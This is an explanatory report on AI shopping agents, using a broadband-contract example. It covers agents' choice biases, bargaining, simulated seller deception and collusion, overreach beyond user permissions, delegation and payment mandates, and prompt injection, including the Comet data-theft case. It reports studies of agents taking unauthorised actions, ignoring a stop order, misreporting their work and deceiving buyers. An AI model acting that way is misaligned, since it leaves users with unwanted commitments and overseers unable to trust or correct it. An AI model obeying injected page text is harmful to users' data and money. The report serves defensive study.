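Sellers can influence agents with much milder tactics than fake awards. Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed two rows of four products, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something good for a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings so that they could separate the effect of a label from the quality of the product that carried it.

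All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price, compared with an increase of about 17% for Gemini.

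Labels mattered as well. A product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time rose or fell as follows:

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

An agent can reasonably give some weight to a platform's recommendation, which may reflect sales or returns that the agent can't see. Giving weight to a product's position is harder to justify, because the researchers had shuffled the products and position carried no information. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position also affected their choices when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page, so using a programming interface would not remove the effect.

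Bansal and colleagues, however, found that two models that both teams tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose about evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their position in a search list. This is probably because those agents could write to several businesses before deciding, whereas the agents in the mock shop had to pick directly from the page. An agent's bias therefore seems to depend on how it shops as well as on its model.

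The agents also missed small price differences. When one of several identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. Older models did worse. When the discount was 1%, GPT-4o missed it in over a quarter of trials. On a €35-a-month contract, that discount is 35 cents a month, so the user would hardly care. The agents made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%.

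Rewriting a product description could help the seller too. Allouah and colleagues had a second model revise one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features, and the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. A seller can try many versions cheaply and keep whichever works.

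Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of such wording in money. They showed an agent two equivalent products, added one sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, they tested six kinds of wording. At equal prices, the agent chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time for every kind, so all six looked equally strong. But the price increase needed to offset the wording ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the strongest effect carried over to broadband, one sentence could make a €34 tariff as attractive to the agent as an equivalent one at €28.

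Some of that may be sensible, since "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is useful information if it is true. But one of the largest premiums came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" for one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" for the other. These mean the same thing, so an agent that pays more for the first product because of the wording is making a mistake.

Most of this evidence concerns older models. An October 2026 paper by Buecheler and colleagues again found that order and wording sway agents, but their main model was GPT-4o. The newest kind of model they tested, Jev, outputs a probability for each choice instead of text. Most of the wording did not sway it, but the strongest claims of popularity did. In *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, a model must resist the pull of the first proposal before its preferences can be measured. There seems to be no direct repeat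 of the Magentic Marketplace experiment on 2026 models, so the 100% figure may not describe the agents that people use now. But newer models may still have the problem. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

Forced choices also leave out the option of buying nothing. Buecheler and colleagues cite a benchmark drawn from 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which language models tended to make more purchases than the shoppers did. The broadband user asked for a replacement, but if an agent finds only slightly better offers, it should perhaps tell her to keep what she has.

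### Bargaining with another agent

Most broadband companies publish their prices, but customers can often negotiate some terms, such as the connection fee or a discount for staying. If the customer and the company both use agents to negotiate, the outcome may depend on whose agent is better.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how agents bargain over people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their agents then traded for them on the company's chat system without going back to them for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone had the strong model Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the range, instead. The employees carried out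 the trades from one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Both differences are statistically significant and large compared with the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic also reports that prices averaged $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 between two Opus agents, but this is weaker evidence because the items may have differed.

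The people who got worse deals don't seem to have noticed. After the trading, participants saw their results from all four versions without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily arise by chance. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. The sample is too small to rule out that some of them sensed a difference. The broadband user will see only one outcome, so they won't be able to make even this comparison.

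The experiment is limited because the traders were colleagues who had volunteered and because Anthropic, which ran it, sells both models. Still, the main result agrees with simulations by Zhu and colleagues (2025). *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises those simulations as showing large differences between models, along with overspending and unreasonable deals.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that instructions did have an effect, so the question remains open. It matters because users can change their instructions far more easily than their provider's model.

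Who names the first price seems to matter more consistently. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and prices were lower when the buyer opened. Weaker models also made odd concessions. One buyer went from $480 down to $475 and then $450, but then agreed to pay $480. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) shows that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, still anchors on opening offers when it negotiates with itself over supply contracts, though the link between the opening offer and the final terms was much weaker when the seller went first. The broadband user may want to tell the agent to propose €28 before the company's agent quotes a price.

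Training can remove some of these weaknesses. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent facing three buyers whose opening bids were between $9 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who bid $10.50 and ignored the others, one of whom could have paid $40.11. It captured 1.5% of the available surplus, the gap between the lowest price the seller could accept and the most the buyer could pay. After training, it quoted $34.99 to all three, watched how they reacted and held out until the buyer with the largest budget offered $32.50. It captured 84.7% of the surplus.

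The exact percentages mean little because they come from two sample negotiations. But a company that negotiates with thousands of customers has a good reason to pay for such training, while a single customer does not and depends on her provider to do it. She probably couldn't tell from her own contract whether the provider had done the training.

### Deception and collusion

A seller's agent can also cheat. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which all buyers and sellers used GPT-4o. In each round, a seller decided what quality to make and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. In one version, the only protection was a public record of good and bad ratings, which appeared with a delay. In the other, sellers could also put down a deposit that they would lose if a buyer successfully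 challenged a false claim.

The seller's profit per item is

Profit = P − C − δ × E

where P is the price for the advertised quality, C is the cost of the quality actually made, E is the deposit, and δ is 1 after a successful challenge and 0 otherwise. Suppose high-quality goods sell for €10 and cost €6 to make, low-quality goods cost €2, and the deposit is €9. An honest seller earns €4. A seller who passes off low quality as high earns €8 without a deposit, but loses €1 if there is a deposit and the buyer challenges.

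Much as these incentives suggest, the agents misrepresented quality when only ratings restrained them, and did so less when deposits were available. Mehta and colleagues (2025) had found the same pattern with AI sellers and human buyers. A broadband provider could similarly put down a deposit that the customer receives if the line doesn't reach 100 Mbit/s. Deposits work only if buyers complain, and an agent could make that easier by measuring the speed and filing the claim.

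*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studied outright theft between trading agents. Eighteen agents, all using the model DeepSeek-V3, each made one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 point to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it, so an agent that made two units and swapped them for two it needed gained 4 points. But an agent could take the other side's goods and deliver nothing. The researchers compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds while adding disruptive traders. Mediation, which let a neutral program carry out the exchange for both sides, worked best. The strongest attack the researchers devised against it reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, and the market kept working.

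The agents' instructions said they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own points, so the experiment doesn't show how agents behave by default. But a company might well give its sales agent similar instructions. Better reasoning may not make agents more cooperative. Ng and Shen cite Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who had models decide how much to pay into a common fund. Conventional models contributed 69% to 94%, while models trained to reason at length contributed 27% to 63%.

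Collusion can harm buyers even if every seller describes its product honestly and delivers it. Collusion is tacit when companies keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to match a price cut. Suppose two broadband companies share 1,000 customers equally, each customer costs €25 a month to serve, and both companies charge €33. Each makes a profit of €4,000 a month. If one cuts its price to €31 and wins every customer, it makes €6,000 a month until its rival matches the cut, after which both make €3,000. The cut is attractive if the rival takes several months to react, but a mistake if the rival's pricing agent reacts within the hour.

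Some evidence suggests that language models can collude, but little of it comes from markets like this one. Lei and colleagues cite work by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) in which agents coordinated and colluded in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a milder pattern that doesn't require collusion. The first offer influenced even agents on the other side of the market, and agents improved on the best current offer by the smallest possible amount, so competition lowers prices slowly.

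Customers' agents could lower prices or help keep them high. If they move customers to the cheapest tariff within a day, a company gains more from cutting its price before its rivals do. But customers' agents need public prices to switch quickly, and rival companies' agents can use the same prices to match the cut. If both companies stay at €33, even a loyal agent that compares every offer can't find the user a lower price.

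## Permissions and how they are enforced

An agent that searches and bargains well can still do things its user never allowed. To see how this happens, it helps to separate what the user meant, what she said, what the agent is technically able to do, and what it does. In the broadband case these can come apart in four ways:

| Gap | Broadband example | Result | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| She meant more than she said | The agent picks a company her neighbour has warned her about | A contract that fits her instruction but not her wishes | Questions before the order |
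| The agent can do more than she allowed | The login it uses also gives access to her mobile contract | No harm yet, but a mistake could be expensive | Narrower access |
| The agent can do less than she asked | The old company's interface has no command for cancelling | She pays for two contracts | Another route, or a report that says so |
| The agent does something she didn't allow | It accepts a 24-month term to get a lower price | Overreach | Software that blocks the order |

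Only the 24-month contract is overreach, an action outside the scope she set. Picking the unpopular company is a misunderstanding, and no permission system would catch it, because she never ruled that company out. The agent's access to her mobile contract does no harm while the agent behaves well, so she probably won't notice it until something goes wrong.

An agent's overreach can be a problem even when it causes no damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an agent which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotions. She loses nothing important, but she can no longer assume that asking this agent for advice is safe.

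### How often agents overreach

Zhang and colleagues expanded 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions into a test of 286 tasks in areas such as shopping, travel, finance and office work. Each task has completion criteria and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one, the agent may read a forum to find out why some code won't compile, but it may not post there from the user's account. The test environment does not block the forbidden actions, but the agent can always finish the task without them.

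Agents overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The runs covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs. The best combination, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, overreached in 10.5% of runs, and the worst in 26.6%. Rates in everyday use may be quite different, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

The comparisons within the test are more informative. Extra reasoning made no overall difference to how often the agents overreached (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high effort). In matched tasks, they overreached almost as often when the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%). They also overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so protecting agents from attackers would leave much of the problem in place.

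Newer models are not necessarily better at staying within their permissions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model went beyond its task without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance that persistence against staying within limits. An agent that tries to work around missing permissions will finish more tasks but also exceed its authority more often.

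Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that the model also sometimes failed to tell users accurately what it had done or left out. This makes overreach worse, since a user who doesn't learn of an unwanted order can't cancel it in time. All three accounts rely on Wall Street Journal reporting and give no rates, so it's hard to say how large the problem was.

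### Limits in words and limits in software

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it. When researchers removed an explicit statement of scope from the prompt, the rate of unrequested actions by the coding agent Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The broadband user should therefore tell the agent not to touch other contracts or add services. The result also suggests that tests which spell out the scope make agents look safer than they are with ordinary users.

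A limit stated in words works only if the model follows it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. It did not stop when she told it to. Agents in the long OSWorld 2.0 tasks also forgot limits that the user had stated at the start.

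A limit enforced by software doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgement. If a payment service blocks every charge above €35, the agent can't make one, whatever it has read or forgotten. But software can only enforce rules it can check. It can compare an amount, a payee or a date with a rule, but it can't easily determine whether a company is reliable. It also can't prevent every misuse of an action it allows. An agent with permission to email the old broadband company could mention the user's income while negotiating.

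A sensible arrangement uses both. The user's instruction guides the agent's choices, and software blocks the actions that would cost her most.

### Why a password grants too much

The easiest way for the customer to let the agent cancel her old contract is to give it her password. The company then can't tell the agent from the customer. The agent can read the contract and give notice, but it can also change her bank details, order a television package or lock her out. Its access lasts until she changes the password, and changing it also cuts off any other program that uses it. If she uses the same password elsewhere, the agent may have access there too.

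A delegated-access token is a piece of data that a service accepts in place of a password, but only for certain requests. Services usually issue these tokens using the OAuth 2.0 standard. Suppose someone wants a calendar app to read her flight times from an airline. She logs in with the airline and approves that access, and the airline's system gives the app a token. The app never sees her password and can't use the token to book a flight. If she withdraws the token, her password and her other apps keep working.

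A token for the broadband account could allow the agent to read the contract and give notice, and nothing else, but only if the company offers those permissions separately. If the company offers only access to the whole account, the token gives the agent almost as much access as a password would, though the customer can still revoke the token by itself. If the company offers no tokens, the agent has to work on screen in a logged-in browser, and the only technical limits on it are those its provider has built into the program that performs the clicks.

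### A signed delegation

An ordinary OAuth token lets a program in but needn't identify the agent behind it or describe its job. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding this information. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. It has four steps:

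1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token with information about her.
2. She registers the agent there, or the agent's provider does so in the background. The agent receives its own identity token, which contains a unique identifier and can also list its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that authorises this agent to act for her. It can include the goal and the limits, and should include an expiry time or a web address for revocation. It also refers to the other two tokens, for example through a hash, a short code computed from a document that changes if anyone alters the document. A thief therefore can't attach her delegation to a different agent.
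4. The agent presents the tokens to the broadband company. The company's software checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together, and grants only the access they allow.

Software can enforce limits on an agent only if they are precise enough. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "replace my broadband contract", from limits on resources, such as which accounts, files and payment cards the agent may use. They build on resource limits because a program can list accounts and files but not every step that replacing a contract might involve.

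To spare the user from writing formal rules, a language model translates her wording. In one of the paper's examples, she allows access to directories about "projectAlpha" but not to financial folders. The model lists the project's directories and adds a rule that denies access to "financials2023". She corrects the rules if necessary and approves them, and ordinary software then enforces them. The broadband user might write "only deal with my broadband" and receive these rules to approve:

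- Read the broadband contract: allowed
- Give notice on the broadband contract: allowed
- Read or change the mobile contract: denied
- Change bank details or password: denied

The translation is probably the weakest part. If the company bundles her broadband and mobile service, the model might write a rule that lets the agent cancel the whole bundle, and she could easily miss this in a long list. South and colleagues acknowledge that users will overlook such errors, that an attacker might manipulate the model into writing looser rules, and that rules can go out of date as accounts change. They left testing how reliable the translation is to later work.

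The design also creates a privacy risk, because the identity provider could track which services a user's agents visit. Digital credentials that users store themselves and show directly to each service would reduce this risk, but they would require more new software. South and colleagues expect mixtures of the two approaches to be the most practical.

### The broadband contract as a payment mandate

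Payment companies are now building similar signatures into purchases. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists several competing schemes, including OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. AP2 sets out the user's limits field by field.

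AP2 uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be "open", meaning it contains conditions for a future purchase, or "closed", meaning it authorises one particular purchase.

If the user is present, she approves the finished order herself. If she wants the agent to order without her, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has her approve open mandates first. She does this on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. With the fields from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, her open mandates could look like this:

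| Mandate | Field | Value for the broadband contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Type | `mandate.checkout.open.1` |
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | The broadband companies she accepts |
| Checkout | Line items | The tariffs she accepts, quantity 1 |
| Checkout | Contract term (new constraint) | At most 12 months |
| Checkout | Speed (new constraint) | At least 100 Mbit/s |
| Checkout | Agent's public key | Only the agent with the matching secret key can use the mandate |
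| Checkout | Created and expires | Now, and ten days from now |
| Payment | Type | `mandate.payment.open.1` |
| Payment | Amount range | At most 3,500 cents per payment, in EUR |
| Payment | Recurrence | Monthly, at most 12 payments |
| Payment | Budget | €420 in total |
| Payment | Allowed payees | The same broadband companies |
| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | Her debit card |
| Payment | Reference | The hash of the checkout mandate |
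| Payment | Execution date | Between now and 12 months from now |
| Payment | Agent's public key | The same key as above |
| Payment | Created and expires | Now, and 12 months from now |

AP2 has no ready-made constraint for contract term or speed. Developers can define new constraints, but they have to give each one a unique name and specify what data it contains and how a program should evaluate it. The broadband company's software would also have to support the new constraints. If the company can't confirm that an order meets her conditions, it can send the agent back to her for approval.

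Suppose the agent finds the 12-month contract for 150 Mbit/s at €33. The company signs the order, and the agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates that contain the order's hash, the payee, the card and the amount, 3,300 cents. The company's software checks the order against the checkout conditions. Whoever manages her card checks the payment conditions and releases a payment token for this order only.

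These checks mean that the user has to make some decisions that the original instruction left open. If the company adds a €60 connection fee to the first bill, the charge comes to €93 and the payment fails. She then has to decide whether the fee counts towards her limit.

But limits on payments don't limit what she owes. The tariff that costs €29.99 for six months and €44.99 afterwards would pass the amount check when the agent orders it. The seventh payment would fail, but the contract would still bind her. With a 24-month contract at €34, payments under the mandate would stop after 12 months, while she still owed €408. The conditions on the order therefore matter more than the payment limit. She could require that the price not rise during the term, which would also avoid telling the company that she is willing to pay €35.

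The broadband company checks the checkout conditions, even though it gains from the sale. The documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. Still, if the company ignores the user's conditions, the checkout mandate gives her a signed record of them and of the order. Who bears the loss is a separate legal question.

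AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker and aims to limit the damage it can do, but it can't make the agent choose the best offer. The mandates cover only the purchase, so the agent needs separate permission, such as the narrow token described earlier, to cancel the old contract.

### Expiry, revocation and using authority twice

An agent's authority should end when its task does, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. In the table, the checkout mandate can expire after ten days, but the payment mandate has to last a year if the agent makes the monthly payments. She could avoid the year-long mandate by authorising only the first payment and letting the company charge her card afterwards, as it would for any other customer.

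The user also needs a way to stop the agent early. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that delegation is legitimate only if the user can suspend, change or revoke it. He also argues that an agent shouldn't get its authority from default settings or from the user's acceptance of a platform's general terms. For example, someone who installs a shopping agent hasn't agreed to let it sign a broadband contract.

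Revocation works only if the service checks for it. If the service checks a token once and then accepts it for an hour, the agent could place an order almost an hour after the user has revoked its authority. Checking before every request would close this gap but slow the agent down, so it makes sense to check before an order or cancellation and rely on a short expiry for reading the account. *Provable Authority* proposes a fresh check whenever someone relies on an authorisation. Even then, revocation can't undo an order that has already gone through.

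An agent might also use the same authority twice. Suppose it orders from two companies at the same moment, at €33 and €34 a month. Each order is within the limit, but if the checks run in parallel, each may miss the other order, leaving the user with two new contracts. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse a mandate in this way unless it has received a rejection. It allows payment companies to refuse overlapping requests but doesn't require them to. *Provable Authority* describes a system that sets the amount aside before issuing a single-use permission. The second order would then fail because the first had already used the allowance.

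### Passing work to another agent

The broadband agent may use other agents, perhaps one that checks addresses and one that handles cancellations. The address checker needs the user's address but not her card details. The cancellation agent needs her contract number and permission to give notice, but it does not need to see which new tariffs she is considering.

This gives a simple rule. If A₁ is the set of actions the user allowed the first agent, and Aₖ is what the agent k places along the chain may do, then

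Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ

so no agent can pass on authority it doesn't have. In practice each set should be much smaller than the one before, because the next agent does only part of the job. Money needs an additional rule, that all the budgets an agent hands out must not exceed what remains of its own. Otherwise it could give three other agents a limit of €35 a month each, and together they could spend €105. No authority further down the chain should outlast the original, and revoking the original should revoke the rest.

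One reason for caution when agents hand tasks to other agents is that the user chose only the first agent and may never learn about the others. Another is that limits can get lost or distorted. "No more than 12 months" might become "about a year" in one agent's message to the next. If each handover has a 5% chance of dropping or distorting a limit, there is about a 14% chance of this happening at least once in three handovers.

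South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent should translate the limits into precise rules for its own system and send them back for the first agent or the user to approve and record. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data, and the accounting agent replies that it will read only two columns of one dataset. The first agent or the user can then spot a misunderstanding before the receiving agent acts. The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between shopping agents, so its mandates do not yet solve this problem.

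### When the agent should ask

The agent can also stop and ask. A rough rule is that it should do so when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, q is the chance that she notices this when asked, L is what the action would cost her, and c is the cost of interrupting her. At €20 an hour, a minute of her time costs 33 cents. If a wrong order costs €200 and she would catch half of them, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a wrong order exceeds about 0.3%. For opening another tariff page, where a mistake costs almost nothing, it should never ask.

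This supports OpenAI's advice that an agent ask before making payments or entering personal data. It should usually also ask before deleting things or agreeing to terms. The same goes for cancelling the old contract, even after she has approved the new one, because the wrong end date could leave her without internet for a week.

The rule depends heavily on q, and some evidence suggests that q is low. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's original requests. One group approved or rejected each action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions automatically. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

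The advance rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 on average, but they weakened protection. The share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with rules than when people decided on each action, and 14.5 points lower than with the automatic review. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first difference is 8.1 to 32.1 points. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

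The main reason seems to be that people chose to be asked later and then said yes. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, 133 did so because a participant approved them. The group's 35 people each set four rules and faced seven overreaching actions, so about 60% of the 245 overreaching actions went through.

People who see too many requests stop reading them, and this fatigue is a common explanation for this kind of approval. South and colleagues also warn of it. But fatigue alone doesn't explain Yan's result, because the group with the most requests blocked more overreach than the group with rules. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that the system had already filtered out anything dangerous, but the three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't confirm this. Some participants may also have liked an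 action that nobody had asked for, and none of them had real money at stake.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This is only a correlation, and the user was a program designed to refuse every proposal outside the scope. Real people are less strict, so asking them probably helps less.

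Better requests might raise q. "Continue with your order?" gives the user nothing to check. A useful request for the broadband contract would contain:

- the company, tariff and speed
- the price in every month, the total over the term and any fees
- the term, the start date and the end date of the old contract
- the personal data the agent will send
- what she can still undo afterwards, and until when
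- anything that departs from her instruction or that she left open

The request might read: "Fibre 150, €33 a month for 12 months, €396 in total, plus a €60 connection fee. You didn't say whether fees count towards your €35 limit. With the fee, the average is €38." The user can check this in under a minute and see the one decision she has to make. Yan's requests described each action without recommending approval, which is a sensible default because the agent has usually already judged the action to be a good idea. A request like this would make each confirmation more useful, however often the law eventually requires an agent to ask.

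If the agent writes the approval request itself, the request will repeat anything the agent has misread. When the user approves a finished purchase under AP2, the trusted surface displays the mandate, which includes the order the merchant signed. If the broadband contract ran for 24 months, she would see that in the company's order, even if the agent had told her it was 12.

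## How outsiders can redirect an agent through what it reads

An outsider can deliberately interfere with an agent by placing text in something the agent will read. If the agent wrongly treats that text as an instruction, this is a prompt injection. The text may be in a web page, a customer review, an email or a document, and its author needs no access to the user's computer or accounts.

This already happens outside laboratories. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a collection of test pages for browser agents, includes 32,187 cases built on injections that appeared on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. That number doesn't measure how common injections are across the web, or how many of these would have worked.

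### Why a model can mistake a page for its user

When the broadband agent opens a tariff page, the program around the model puts the user's instruction and the page's content into the same input. The program can label which part is which, and developers train models to give the user's words priority. But the model processes the labels like the rest of the input, and nothing in its construction stops the page from influencing what it does next.

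Databases had a similar problem when attackers began typing database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the customer's entry, so that the database never runs the entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because one network processes instructions and other text as a single stream.

An agent cannot ignore every instruction on a web page. It has to respond when a page asks for a postcode before showing prices, or explains that customers must give notice by letter. It therefore has to judge whether following an instruction would serve the user's request, and attackers will try to make their instructions look as if they would.

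### How injection differs from fraud, mistakes and overreach

| Problem | Broadband example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud on a person | A fake broadband company persuades the user to pay a deposit | She believes a lie |
| The agent's own mistake | The agent reads a 24-month term as 12 months | Nobody interfered |
| Overreach without an attacker | The agent adds a television package because the bundle looks like a bargain | The agent exceeds its scope unprompted |
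| Prompt injection | Text in a customer review leads the agent to send her contract to a stranger | The agent takes the stranger's text for an instruction |

A fake tariff can fool an agent just as it can fool a person. The agent is still trying to do what the user asked, but with wrong information. After a prompt injection, it works towards something the attacker wants instead.

Injection often leads to overreach, as when the agent sends away the user's contract. But an attacker could also steer the agent from a €28 tariff to a €34 one that meets all her limits, and no permission check would catch the switch. An agent that resists overreach may therefore still be vulnerable to injection, and the reverse is also possible. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports separate improvements on the two problems, with the model less likely than recent models to act outside its boundaries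 and better than Opus 5 at resisting injection.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had no access to those records asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

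The compiler had permission for everything it did, but it used that permission to carry out someone else's request, and the computer couldn't distinguish the compiler's authority from that person's.

An AI browser can repeat this mistake on a larger scale. Ordinary browsers follow the "same-origin policy", a rule that stops one website from reading another's data, so a page with broadband reviews can't read the user's email in the next tab. But an agent that works across tabs may be able to read both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could get the agent to read data from other sites, even though the policy still applied to the pages themselves.

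### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An injection can steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads content that an outsider can influence, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

The broadband agent has all three. It has the user's address and contract number and may be logged in to her email. It reads tariff pages and reviews by strangers. It can fill in forms and write to companies. If it had no private data, an injection could still make it give her a bad recommendation, but there would be nothing to steal. If it read only her own contract, an outsider couldn't reach it. If it couldn't send anything, it couldn't pass her data on even when hijacked. This last condition is hard to meet on the web, because even opening a page sends a request to whoever runs it.

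An attacker could steal money through an agent that reads untrusted pages and can make payments, even if the agent has no access to private documents.

### The Comet case

In July 2025, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found such a flaw in Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025) explains that when a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a page, Comet passed part of the page to its language model without distinguishing it from the user's request. In Brave's tests, text on a page could make the assistant collect the user's email address and a one-time password and send them to an attacker, according to The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser*. Many services use these short codes to confirm a login, so an attacker who has one may be able to get into an account.

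The user in this scenario asked only for a summary, but the assistant that wrote it could also act in her logged-in browser. Someone who uses an agent only for advice can therefore still be at risk if the product can also take actions.

According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity issued a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further tests then showed that the protection was still incomplete, so Brave reported the problem again. Brave competes with Perplexity and was building a similar assistant, so it had a reason to publicise the flaw but also first-hand knowledge of the problem. Its findings came from tests and don't show that anyone lost data.

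### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures, broken down by the kind of system the agent operates. These are some of its results from 2026:

| Model | Test | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a screen, 1 attempt | No | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a screen, up to 200 attempts | No | 78.6% |
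| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a screen, up to 200 attempts | Yes | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 129 browser environments | No | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 129 browser scenarios | Yes, unless the company specifies otherwise | 0% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat reports, and the zero for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional attackers work on websites it had kept out of the model's training.

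The fall from 31% to zero in two months is impressive, but it may overstate how much the model itself improved. The 31% is a rate without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that its evaluations include them unless otherwise specified. Zero successes in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out risk. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet on the web, up to about 2.3% of such situations could still be vulnerable, at a 95% confidence level, and real attackers will look for those situations rather than choose at random.

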